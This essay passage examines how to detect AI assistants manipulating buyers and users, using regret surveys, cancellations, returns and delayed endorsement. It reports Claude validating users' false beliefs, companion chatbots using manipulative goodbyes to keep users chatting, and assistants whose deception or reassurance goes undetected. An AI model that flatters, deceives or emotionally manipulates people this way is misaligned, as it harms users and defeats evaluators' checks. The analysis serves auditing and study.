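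For actions, the researchers required that the user had done something specific because of Claude, and that they regretted it, resented it or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement. They told the model that "regret alone is insufficient". A user who wrote that she had made a terrible decision last week would not count, because she hadn't connected the decision to Claude. A user who complained that sending an email Claude wrote had backfired would have made that connection.

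The model flagged signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. It flagged no cases of distorted value judgements. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably underestimates, since most people who regret following advice have no reason to tell the assistant.

In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and felt that the words weren't their own or that they should have trusted their intuition. In another cluster of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or a love interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships or confronted people over these beliefs, but most users in this cluster said they still believed them and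 didn't express regret.

Feedback probably explains much of this difference. People who sent a message soon got an angry reply or found that the recipient had blocked them. Those who believed they were under surveillance got no such correction, and Claude kept agreeing with them. Under the rule for beliefs, users counted if they declared firm conviction in something false or acted on it, whether or not they regretted it. Requiring regret here as well would have excluded most of the people in this cluster.

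Requiring users to blame the AI reduces false positives, but it must also exclude some people whom an assistant has deceived. The researchers warned the model that "I'm so stupid" doesn't by itself show that the AI caused anything. That precaution is sensible, but the woman with the washing machine might say the same words when she reads about the age limit. In the experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues, participants tended to blame technology less than they blamed people, so self-blame may be especially common after advice from an AI.

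### Approval ratings

Claude users can also give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in the same way. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions.

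The low ratings are not independent evidence that users notice bad influence and mark it down, because the researchers used regret to help define distorted actions and value judgements. People who complain that an assistant made them do something they regret will naturally give it a thumbs down. The ratings for distorted beliefs have a milder form of the same problem, because a user who thanked Claude for opening his eyes could count as having adopted a false belief, and grateful users tend to give a thumbs up.

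The above-average ratings for risky conversations are better evidence, since the definition of risk depends less on whether the user was pleased. They suggest that many users don't notice a risk of distortion or don't mind it. However, only some users leave ratings, and we don't know how they would have rated a franker answer.

The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If someone followed Claude's advice on Monday and complained about it in a new chat on Friday, neither conversation would count. Monday's would contain no regret, and Friday's would not contain the AI behavior that led the user to act, which the rule also required. The study therefore captures regret mainly when people return to the original chat, or act and report back during it, so it is much better suited to detecting regret about drafted messages than about insurance policies.

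### Regret depends on finding out

The main weakness of regret as a signal is that people must first discover that something was wrong, so the most successful deception produces the least regret.

Let *d* be the share of manipulated buyers who have found out by the time of the survey, and *r* the share of those who report regret once they know. Let *b* be the background rate of regret among everyone else. The share of manipulated buyers who report regret is then:

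*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

In the earlier insurance example, 10% of genuine buyers and 30% of manipulated buyers reported regret. If 70% of manipulated buyers who find out they were manipulated report regret, and the rest report it at the same 10% rate as genuine buyers, then one third of the manipulated buyers had found out. With the other figures unchanged, the likelihood ratio depends only on the share who find out.

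| Share of manipulated buyers who have found out | Share of manipulated buyers who report regret | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 13% | 1.3 |
| One third | 30% | 3 |
| All | 70% | 7 |

Suppose the shop in that example switches to a new assistant that also manipulates 100 in 1,000 people, but with claims that are harder to check, so only 5% of those manipulated find out. The overall regret rate falls from 12% to 10.3%, so a manager who judged the assistants by regret would choose the one that deceives people more effectively.

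The likelihood ratio can fall below 1. Buyers whom an assistant flattered about their judgement may feel less regret than people who decided carefully and still have doubts. Regret would then be weak evidence that the choice was genuine.

### When the facts come out

Regret is still useful for detecting deceptions that ordinary events soon expose. It is most useful when nearly every buyer has, before the survey, experienced an event that contradicts what the assistant led them to believe.

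| What the assistant led the person to believe | What would reveal the truth | Who is likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The product has a feature that it lacks | Using the product | Most buyers, within days |
| A drafted message will go down well | The recipient's reply | Most senders, often within hours |
| The price goes up at midnight | The same price the next day | Buyers who look again |
| The plan covers an old washing machine | A refused claim | Buyers whose machine breaks down |
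| The more expensive fund is the cheaper one | A comparison of what both funds paid | Few investors |
| A charity spends its donations well | An independent investigation | Very few donors |

For the first two rows, a low regret rate is fairly reassuring if people answer the survey honestly. For the last two rows, it means very little, because almost nobody has learned anything that could cause regret. The investors in the Bayreuth experiment were fairly satisfied with advice to choose the worse fund, and investors outside a laboratory seldom check what the other fund would have paid.

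People can learn the facts and still not realise they were manipulated. A customer who sees the same price the next morning may assume the shop extended its offer. The man who feared another flood has no false belief to correct. He would have to recognise how the assistant exploited his fear, which he wouldn't learn from a refused claim or a delivered parcel.

### When to ask

An early survey is less affected by luck. In *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, a four-year study of people who chose between screening tests, the researchers measured regret before participants had their results. They argue that any regret was therefore more likely to concern how people had decided. But an early survey often reaches deceived buyers before they discover the deception. If the shop had asked about the coin-toss ticket before the toss, the deceived buyers would still have believed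 the false odds and seen nothing to regret.

A late survey gives people more time to find out whether they were misled, but it also lets luck and *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it, affect their answers. A customer who understood that her old machine was over the age limit for cover, and gambled that she wouldn't need it, may later feel that she should have known better. A buyer who was deceived about a lottery ticket that then won may remember having had a good feeling about it all along. Hindsight can therefore create process regret in people who chose sensibly and hide it in people whom the assistant misled.

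Regret at having deferred to an AI also depends on remembering how much it influenced the decision. After eight months, few customers will remember whether the assistant called the plan comprehensive or they assumed it was. An evaluator can check the transcript for what the assistant said, but it won't show what the customer was thinking.

What people regret also changes with time. Diotaiuti and colleagues cite research in which people asked about the past week mostly recalled regretting things they had done, while those asked about the past year more often recalled things they had failed to do. A late survey may therefore miss some regretted purchases, but it may be better at detecting harm from an assistant that talked people out of something, such as seeing a doctor or switching to a cheaper supplier. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on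 cancer patients' fertility decisions, reports that some researchers recommend treating immediate and delayed regret separately for this reason.

Even without such changes, people don't answer the questions identically each time. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, found a test–retest reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between two rounds of answers. Asking people about regret can also change whether they feel it. Marx and Politi (2022), in *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret*, describe a breast cancer patient who began to feel regret because researchers had asked her about it.

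A company should survey buyers about regret at least twice, once soon after the purchase and again when most have had time to judge what they bought. For the appliance plan, the second survey should come near the end of the year and include people who never made a claim. Randomly assigning buyers to two versions of the assistant and surveying both groups at the same two dates won't remove hindsight bias or poor memory, but these should affect both groups similarly unless the versions produce different results.

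### Surveys of regretted AI purchases

News reports have begun to present regret as evidence of bad AI advice. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, September 2026) describes a SmartCustomer survey in which some consumers said they regretted following AI's advice on what to buy. SmartCustomer runs a customer review website, which competes with AI assistants as a source of shopping advice. The survey may still be accurate, but the company benefits if shoppers conclude that they shouldn't rely on AI alone.

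Regret alone also can't justify the headline. A shopper may regret buying an AI-recommended coffee machine because the advice was bad, because she hardly uses it, or because she saw it cheaper the following week. To learn whether AI increased regret, researchers would have to survey the same people, or similar ones, about comparable purchases they made without it.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the results of such surveys. Suppose that shoppers regret 10% of their purchases, whether or not an AI recommended them. When asked about their latest AI-recommended purchase, 10% will report regret. Among shoppers who have made ten such purchases, about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will report regret when asked whether they have *ever* regretted one, assuming that each purchase is independent of the others. The second figure would also rise every year as people made more AI-recommended purchases,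 even if the recommendations stayed just as good.

Asking respondents whether they regret "AI's advice" also suggests to them that the AI is to blame. In a more neutral survey, researchers would first ask how respondents feel about the purchase, then why, and only then whether an assistant played a part. They would also separate people who bought what the assistant recommended from those who only used it to look up a price.

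### Early surveys and reassurance

How much a company gains by asking early depends on how slowly the facts come out. Suppose that 2% of the deceived customers' old washing machines break down each month, and that only a refused claim reveals the age limit. After one month, 2% of these customers have found out, compared with 24% after a year. If, as before, 70% of those who have found out and 10% of those who haven't report regret, the overall rate is 11.2% after one month and 24.4% after twelve. The shop could truthfully announce that, a month after the sale, customers with uncovered machines were barely more likely to report regret than everyone else.

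Early surveys get more replies, and customers remember the conversation better, so it is hard to prove that a company chose an early date to make its assistant look better. An auditor can ask the company to fix the survey dates in advance and to explain how customers would have learned the relevant facts by then.

Reassurance can also come without follow-up messages, since a worried customer may ask the assistant that sold her the plan whether she made a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found many conversations in which users sought validation from Claude, received it, and built further on what it had confirmed. If an assistant responds to doubts about a purchase by validating the purchase, it will talk people out of their regret, even if nobody at the company planned this. A model trained on customers' later ratings of their purchases could also learn to do this.

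An assistant can also make people less likely to blame it. Sharma and colleagues noticed that a model they used to grade responses sometimes gave identical advice different grades only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Users might react similarly. If they are told repeatedly that the decision is entirely theirs, they may later blame only themselves, and a survey that counts regret only when people connect it to the AI would miss their regret.

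Reassurance can be honest, since customers sometimes worry about nothing and a good shop should tell them so. To distinguish honest reassurance from manipulation, an auditor can have the shop send its follow-up message to a random half of buyers, then compare regret with and without the message among those whose appliances the plan doesn't cover. An honest message that explains the age limit should increase regret in this group. If the message lowers regret instead, it is calming people who have good reason to worry.

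## Cancellation, refunds and churn

A customer who regrets buying an insurance plan may never tell anyone, but if she cancels it, the seller has a record. Companies already count cancellations and refunds for their accounts, so this evidence costs them almost nothing to collect, and it shows what people did rather than what they said in a survey. But few people cancel when cancelling is hard, even if they chose badly.

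The exit rate combines cancellations, returns, refunds and disuse. Companies usually count these separately, and each count misses different people.

| Measure | What it counts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rate | Buyers who end a contract within a set period | People who forget, give up or believe they can't cancel |
| Return rate | Items that buyers send back, as a share of items sold | People for whom the item isn't worth the trip to the post office |
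| Refund rate | Buyers who get some or all of their money back | People whose claims the seller refused |
| Churn | Customers at the start of a month who have left by its end | People who stay only because the contract renews itself |
| Disuse | Paying customers who have stopped using the product | People who use a bad purchase because they have paid for it |

The overall churn rate can also hide a problem because it mixes old and new customers. Suppose a service has 1,000 long-standing subscribers, of whom 1% leave each month, and a new assistant signs up another 100, of whom 20% leave in their first month. Overall churn is 30 out of 1,100, or 2.7%, which looks harmless. To notice the problem, the company would have to separately track the subscribers who joined through the assistant.

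### From a bad choice to a recorded exit

A manipulated buyer appears in the exit figures only if she notices the problem, wants to leave, knows how, puts up with the effort and acts in time. The table follows 100 manipulated buyers of the appliance plan through these steps. All the shares are invented, and the first two match the earlier example about regret.

| Step | How it can fail | Share who get past it | Buyers left |
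|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The old washing machine hasn't broken down yet | One third | 33 |
| Want to leave | The assistant reassures her that the plan is good value | 70% | 23 |
| Know how to leave | She thinks a one-year plan can't be cancelled | 80% | 19 |
| Bear the effort | She hangs up after twenty minutes on hold | 60% | 11 |
| Act in time | The refund period ended last week | 50% | 6 |

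The shop would record only 6 of the 100 manipulated buyers as leaving. If 3% of the 900 genuine buyers also leave, perhaps because they have moved house or sold the appliance, that adds 27. The assistant would then have manipulated fewer than one in five of the buyers who left.

People who are ill, very busy or reading in a second language are more likely to drop out at the third and fourth steps. An assistant that mainly manipulates them could therefore have a lower exit rate than one that manipulates confident customers who know their rights.

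Sellers often have some control over whether customers cancel because they set the deadline. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theoretical paper, models the length of a free trial as a way for companies to influence how much attention customers pay. A longer trial gives people more time to judge a service, but also more time to forget that they have to cancel it.

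### Paying for unwanted subscriptions

Most subscriptions continue until the customer cancels. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happens when a subscriber's payment card is replaced because it expired or went missing. The subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, and if she does nothing, the subscription ends.

The researchers used records from a large US card network for August 2017 to December 2021. They chose ten large services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, and followed subscribers whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by about 2 percentage points. In the two months around a card replacement, it fell by about 8 points a month.

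Spending on petrol and groceries with the replaced cards recovered completely, so cardholders had not generally switched to other cards. This makes it less likely that people simply moved their subscriptions to another card, but doesn't rule it out.

Einav and colleagues fitted two models to estimate how much sellers gained from subscribers' inattention. In one, subscribers to the average service consider whether they still want it in only 18% of months. This inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what fully attentive subscribers would have paid, with a range of 14% to 230% across services. Subscribers to the most affected service stayed 14.2 months on average, compared with 3.9 if they had been fully attentive.

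In the other model, subscribers consider every month whether to keep subscribing, but both cancelling and renewing take effort. Under this model, the average increase in revenue was 120%. The card data fit both models reasonably well, so they don't establish which is right. The researchers think inattention probably matters more, but they call the evidence for this circumstantial.

The explanation affects how to interpret the exits. A person who lets a forgotten service lapse probably didn't want it, but someone who lets it lapse to avoid typing in a card number may have wanted it a little. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about a fifth later came back. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that many subscribers would not sign up again if a company cancelled their subscription, but says it is unclear how bad this is.

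On either explanation, a low cancellation rate is poor evidence that subscribers are content. It is also poor evidence about how they decided to subscribe, since someone can sign up fully understanding the terms, lose interest a year later and forget to cancel.

For a better measure, a company could ask a random sample of subscribers to confirm that they want to continue, and end the subscriptions of those who don't reply. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring such a choice every six months would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue from subscribers' inertia, so few companies would probably try this voluntarily.

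### People who expect to forget

Card records include only people who subscribed, and some people may not subscribe because they know they will forget to cancel. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this with 1.39 million readers of a European newspaper.

Between May and August 2018, the newspaper randomly assigned readers who reached its paywall to one of eight trial offers. The trial lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Half of the offers turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, while the other half ended unless the reader chose to continue. Readers could continue with a click, but to cancel they had to phone, write or use a contact page. The researchers left one group out of the main analysis because a technical error had let its members sign up without payment details.

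Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35%. In the first months after the trial, readers who had seen the automatic-renewal offers spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than the others, but this difference disappeared after about a year. Over the trial and the following 20 months, 23% fewer readers in the automatic-renewal groups subscribed at all.

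More than half of the people who stayed subscribed to the newspaper after an automatic-renewal trial did not visit its site in the following two weeks, the only later period with usage data.

Miller and colleagues estimate that people prone to inertia have an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. If 100 such people want to leave, 15 will have done so after one month, 39 after three, 62 after six and 86 after a year. A company that measures exits after 30 days will therefore miss 85 people who had already decided to leave.

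The researchers estimated that 83% to 92% of readers prone to inertia expected it and took it into account when deciding whether to subscribe. The rest expected to cancel on time, and their share among people who took automatic-renewal trials was up to five times their share of the population. A sales assistant that tells hesitant customers "you can cancel whenever you like" could weaken the caution that protects them.

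The experiment also shows why an evaluator must count the people who decline an offer. Automatic renewal produced fewer subscribers overall. Among people who took a trial, however, the share who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal, so a manager who looked only at them would conclude that it was a great success. Automatic renewal brought in slightly more revenue, about 2.5 cents for each reader who saw an offer, but by month 16 this difference was no longer statistically significant.

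These results come from one newspaper, and fewer than one reader in a hundred subscribed. People may be less cautious about a cheaper service, or when an assistant mentions the renewal terms in passing during a friendly conversation.

### Cooling-off periods

Many laws give buyers time to change their minds. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and from life insurance and personal pensions within 30 days.

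A cooling-off period best exposes pressure that wears off quickly. A customer who bought the appliance plan because the price was supposedly about to rise can check the price the next day and withdraw. The cooling-off period does little to help the woman with the eight-year-old washing machine. At the 2% monthly breakdown rate assumed earlier, only about 1% of the deceived buyers will have had a claim refused within 14 days.

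The man who feared another flood may not withdraw either, since he will still remember his flooded kitchen two weeks later. A low withdrawal rate therefore shows at most that few buyers discovered a reason to leave within two weeks. A high rate is ambiguous because buyers don't have to give a reason for withdrawing. Some will have found the same cover for less, and others will have ordered two products to compare them.

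From 19 June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 requires businesses that sell to consumers through a website or app to provide an online withdrawal function, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. It must remain available throughout the withdrawal period, and the business must acknowledge each withdrawal. Consumers no longer have to find a postal address or write their own letter to withdraw.

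The function helps people who know they want to leave, but it doesn't help anyone notice a problem, and it doesn't extend the deadline. It also complicates comparisons over time. A shop's withdrawal rate could rise from 3% in May 2026 to 5% in July even if its assistant was just as honest in both months.

### Early exits as a warning of mis-selling

Some regulators monitor early exits because they suspect that people who leave soon after a sale were badly advised. In the United States, older and disabled people can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of the government's Medicare cover. If a new member changes plan within the first three months, federal rules call this *rapid disenrollment* and generally require the insurer to take back the agent's whole commission. Exceptions cover events unrelated to the sale, such as death or a move out of the plan's area.

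The rule gives agents a financial reason to avoid selling unsuitable plans, but only if members discover the problem early. A member whose agent wrongly said that her doctor accepted the plan will find out at her first appointment, but one whose agent played down the cost of cancer treatment may not find out for years.

Agents can also game the three-month limit. Members whose cover began in January can usually switch plans once before the end of March. After that, many have to wait for the autumn enrolment period to choose a plan for the following year. An agent who persuades an unhappy client not to switch in March can therefore keep the commission for the rest of the year. This lowers rapid disenrollment but leaves the client stuck with the plan for another nine months.

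Life insurance regulators use a longer-term measure called *persistency*, the share of policies still in force after a given time. The Financial Services Authority, the UK's financial regulator until 2013, published persistency rates for policies up to four years old. It reasoned that people who had received good advice would seldom give up a long-term policy early unless their circumstances changed. Indian insurers report persistency at intervals from 13 to 61 months. The 13-month figure shows how many customers continued into a second year.

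Because persistency covers several years, it can reveal unaffordable policies that a three-month measure would miss. But a recession or other change in circumstances can force people to stop paying for policies they chose well. High persistency can be misleading too, because customers may keep an unsuitable policy to avoid losing money by surrendering it early.

Sellers can improve persistency honestly by checking whether customers will be able to afford the premiums. They can also improve it dishonestly, by raising the charge for leaving or by selling more policies with a single upfront premium, which cannot lapse through a missed later payment. Regulators can limit the last tactic by reporting single-premium policies separately.

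Cancellation, refund and churn rates are more informative when a regulator compares agents who sell the same product to similar customers. If one agent's clients leave at three times the usual rate, the regulator has good reason to read that agent's sales records. A regulator can monitor an AI assistant the same way if the seller records which version handled each sale.

### Returns after AI-assisted sales

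A retailer can test a shopping assistant by giving some visitors access to it at random, for example 10,000 out of 20,000, and tracking returns as well as sales in both groups.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 500 | 600 |
| Returns | 50 | 72 |
| Return rate | 10% | 12% |
| Purchases that people kept | 450 | 528 |

The return rate rose by only 2 percentage points, but the 100 additional purchases came with 22 additional returns. If the assistant changed nothing about the other 500 sales, people returned 22% of the purchases it added, more than twice the usual rate. The retailer might still be pleased, since customers kept 78 more purchases than before.

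The extra returns don't prove manipulation, because the assistant may have attracted hesitant shoppers, who return more whatever they buy. The retailer could check by comparing the assistant with one that has no instruction to sell, and by asking customers why they are returning things. "It didn't have the feature the assistant described" is much stronger evidence of manipulation than "wrong size".

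Return rates are also insensitive to small losses. In the clothing experiment by Zac and Gal, the customised assistant raised average spending by just over a euro, and few people would return a T-shirt to recover that. An assistant could overcharge thousands of customers in this way without affecting the return rate.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

An AI system can also interfere while someone is trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this in apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. They had a language model play a user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and say goodbye. They did this 200 times in each of six popular apps.

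In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss or pretended to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for mental wellbeing, produced no such replies.

The researchers then tested whether these messages work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table comes from this second group.

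| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
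| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The hint about one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, while other replies made people angry enough to write back. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by the number of messages would count these conversations as successes.

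The hint kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly change their intention to leave the app. A company that tested all six replies and chose the one with the lowest stated intention to leave would end up with the most effective manipulation.

The conversations were brief, and the participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to. Their intentions towards a fictional app may also be a poor guide to what real users do. Still, the experiment gives companies a reason to be cautious about letting a chatbot handle cancellations. A customer who asks it to end her subscription could receive a similar hint about an offer she hasn't seen yet.

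### The Amazon Prime case

The best-documented example of a company making it hard to leave is Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and video streaming, although it doesn't involve a chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime in 2023. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon tricked millions of people into joining and then deliberately made it difficult to cancel.

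Many people joined Amazon Prime while buying something else. Before they could pay, Amazon showed them a page with a large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a much less noticeable link for declining. Clicking the button started a free trial that renewed automatically, at $14.99 a month by the time of the complaint. One version for mobile phones enrolled customers even if they abandoned their order.

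Amazon had evidence that some people were joining Prime without meaning to. The FTC cites an internal survey from early 2019 in which some people who cancelled Prime said they had never intended to join. The public version of the complaint redacts the number. An internal memo from the same year listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a customer problem.

The FTC alleges that a senior executive told staff in June 2019 not to fix the problem unless they could keep subscription numbers up. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by subscriber numbers. According to the complaint, executives also reversed changes in December 2020 that would have helped prevent unintended enrolments, and a clearer sign-up process was rejected in an internal memorandum because it would cause a "shock" to business performance.

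Amazon internally called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Courthouse News reported that, according to the FTC, customers had to get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel, compared with one or two clicks to join. Along the way, Amazon offered them discounts and other reasons to stay. It simplified the process for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC sued.

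The court's *Order* (2025) of 17 September granted part of the FTC's request for judgment without a trial and rejected Amazon's. The court found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing information before telling them all the important terms. A jury trial on the remaining allegations began the following week, but the parties settled within days, before a verdict. Amazon said in a statement quoted in PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

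In a settlement with the FTC, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted Prime enrolment or obstacles to cancelling affected 35 million people. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, clear information about its price and renewal, and an easy way to cancel using the same method as signing up.

### What obstruction does to the figures

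Suppose 200 of 1,000 subscribers want to leave. If leaving is easy, all 200 go and the exit rate is 20%. If the company adds enough pages and questions to the cancellation process that half of them give up, the exit rate falls to 10%, although no one has made a better choice. At $14.99 a month, the 100 people who gave up together pay the company an extra $1,499 every month.

This kind of gaming can distort the reasons people give for leaving less than it distorts the exit rate. If 100 of the 200 never meant to subscribe, and they are as likely to give up as the others, they will still make up half of those who cancel. Amazon's 2019 survey was useful for this reason, even though it reached only people who had managed to cancel. But if people who never meant to subscribe give up more often than others, their share of the answers will fall too.

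An auditor can also count attempts to cancel. The company's systems usually record who opened the cancellation page, and the auditor can search chat transcripts for people who asked how to cancel. If 200 people started to cancel and 100 finished, the completion rate would be 50%. Some who stop halfway will have accepted a genuinely better offer, so the auditor should contact a sample of them and ask whether they still want the service. Counting attempts misses people who were put off before they started, or who don't know they are subscribed.

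### When easy returns raise exits

Making it easier to cancel or return a purchase can cause the opposite error. An online shop that introduces free returns will attract people who order shoes in two sizes and plan to send one pair back. Their choice is informed, but a shop that treated returns as evidence of manipulation would count them as victims.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant manipulates 100 of 1,000 buyers. When customers pay for returns, 20% of the manipulated buyers and 5% of the others return their purchases. With free returns, the figures rise to 40% and 25%.

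| | Returns cost money | Returns are free |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated buyers who return the item | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Genuine buyers who return the item | 45 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| Overall return rate | 6.5% | 26.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.6 |
| Share of returns from manipulated buyers | 31% | 15% |

The overall return rate has quadrupled, although the assistant manipulates as many people as before. A return is now weaker evidence that the buyer was manipulated. But customers are better off, because twice as many manipulated buyers now get their money back.

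A company that promises to reduce its return rate has two bad options that are cheaper than improving its assistant: charging for returns, or refusing to sell to people who return a lot, many of whom are simply careful shoppers. Regulators who want to compare assistants by exit rates should require the same return terms for all of them and never reward a company for a low rate without checking how hard it is to leave.

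## Delayed reflective endorsement

Regret and cancellation both depend on a buyer becoming unhappy, and many manipulated buyers never do. An evaluator can instead look for *reflective endorsement*, a person's considered approval of her earlier choice. To measure it, the evaluator waits a set time, contacts the buyer away from the assistant, and asks whether she stands by the choice and why.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists reflective endorsement among the conditions AI systems should meet when they influence what people value. It lists protection against manipulation separately, which is sensible because people can come to approve of choices they were manipulated into.

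Endorsement requires the buyer to make a judgement, which the other signals don't. A customer who has forgotten about her appliance insurance plan isn't dissatisfied, doesn't regret buying it and won't cancel it, but she can't endorse it until she has thought about it. Someone who knowingly bet on a coin toss and lost may wish the coin had landed the other way and still endorse the bet. A customer who cancels the plan because he has sold his appliances may also endorse having bought it.

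### A sample protocol

The appliance shop from the earlier examples could measure endorsement like this:

| Part of the survey | Rule or wording |
|---|---|
| Sample | The shop draws names at random on the day of purchase and keeps people who later cancel. |
| Delay | Four weeks, which the shop fixes in advance. |
| Contact | An independent researcher sends a web form. The assistant sends these customers no messages about the plan before then. |
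| Reminder | "On 3 March you bought a one-year appliance insurance plan for €180. You could also have bought no insurance." |
| Standards | "What matters to you when you decide whether to insure an appliance?" |
| Endorsement | "With that in mind, do you stand by your decision to buy the plan?" (yes, no or not sure) |
| Reason | "Why?", with an empty box and no suggested answers. |
| Way of deciding | "Do you stand by the way you made the decision?" (yes, no or not sure) |

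A four-week delay is a compromise, since by then a bad mood or time pressure has usually passed but most people still remember something about the decision. For a message an assistant drafted, a few days would be enough.

If a user is asked later whether they endorse their choice and answers "not sure", the researcher should accept that answer and not ask again. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect on career choices. The agent's script required a decision at each step, and people who faced more of these demands had more doubts afterwards. The paper recommends treating "I'm not sure" as an answer, because asking a second time produced weaker commitments than waiting.

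The shop also needs a rule for people who don't reply. Suppose 1,000 customers receive the form, 400 answer and 320 say yes. The shop could advertise 80% endorsement, but the true share among all 1,000 could be anything from 32% to 92%, depending on how the other 600 would have answered. The shop should publish both limits, and the researcher should phone a random sample of the 600 to narrow the range.

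### The argument for asking

The case for using endorsement as evidence of a genuine conversion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have standards for their own choices, and these can conflict with what they want at the moment.
2. When people reflect on a choice, they judge it by those standards.
3. A choice that meets a person's own standards is her own.
4. So if she endorses a choice on reflection, it was her own and not the product of manipulation.

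The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of reflective endorsement in 1971. He argued that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, so if he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. On this view, a buyer who stands by a purchase accepts the desire that led to it.

Economists and lawyers use a similar idea to defend *nudges*, which steer people by changing how options are presented without banning any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in their 2008 book *Nudge* that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to prevent nudgers from imposing their own goals.

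People do have standards of this kind, and they sometimes break them without being manipulated, as when they break a diet. Delayed endorsement can therefore produce false positives, where someone rejects a choice that was informed and free of manipulation. For example, someone who buys an expensive concert ticket on impulse, knowing the price and under no pressure, may disapprove a month later because she is supposed to be saving.

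### When there is no settled preference

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, accepts that the title phrase is ambiguous. It is easiest to apply when people already have a clear preference or need help with self-control. It is harder to apply when they would be content with several outcomes, or when a nudge itself affects what they later prefer.

Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers that plan. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Mary endorses her plan in both cases, so the employer can't use her endorsement to decide which plan to choose.

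In his reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) argues that this problem undermines the whole criterion. He says "as judged by themselves" is useful only if it can be used to decide between the judgements a person makes in different contexts, and preferences that depend on the context can't be used to select the context.

The appliance shop could test how far this objection applies to its own customers by having its assistant recommend a basic plan to a random half of them and a premium plan to the rest. If 85% of the buyers in each group later stood by their choice, the shop could not use endorsement to judge which plan suits its customers better.

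In such cases, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly, or looking at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. The shop could have a third group compare the two plans and choose one without a recommendation. If 80% of them chose the basic plan, the shop would have reason to worry about an assistant that sells almost everyone the premium one, even though most buyers endorse their choice.

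Sugden's objection is strongest for close decisions, such as whether peace of mind is worth €180. It is weaker for the clearest cases of deception. The woman with the eight-year-old washing machine wants a plan that covers it, and would presumably want that whichever plan she saw first. She therefore has a good standard for judging her purchase, but she doesn't know that the plan she bought doesn't cover the machine.

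### Standards that change to fit the choice

Even a person's settled standard may come from the situation they are using it to judge. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adapted preferences*, which people form by unconsciously giving up wants they think they can't satisfy. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

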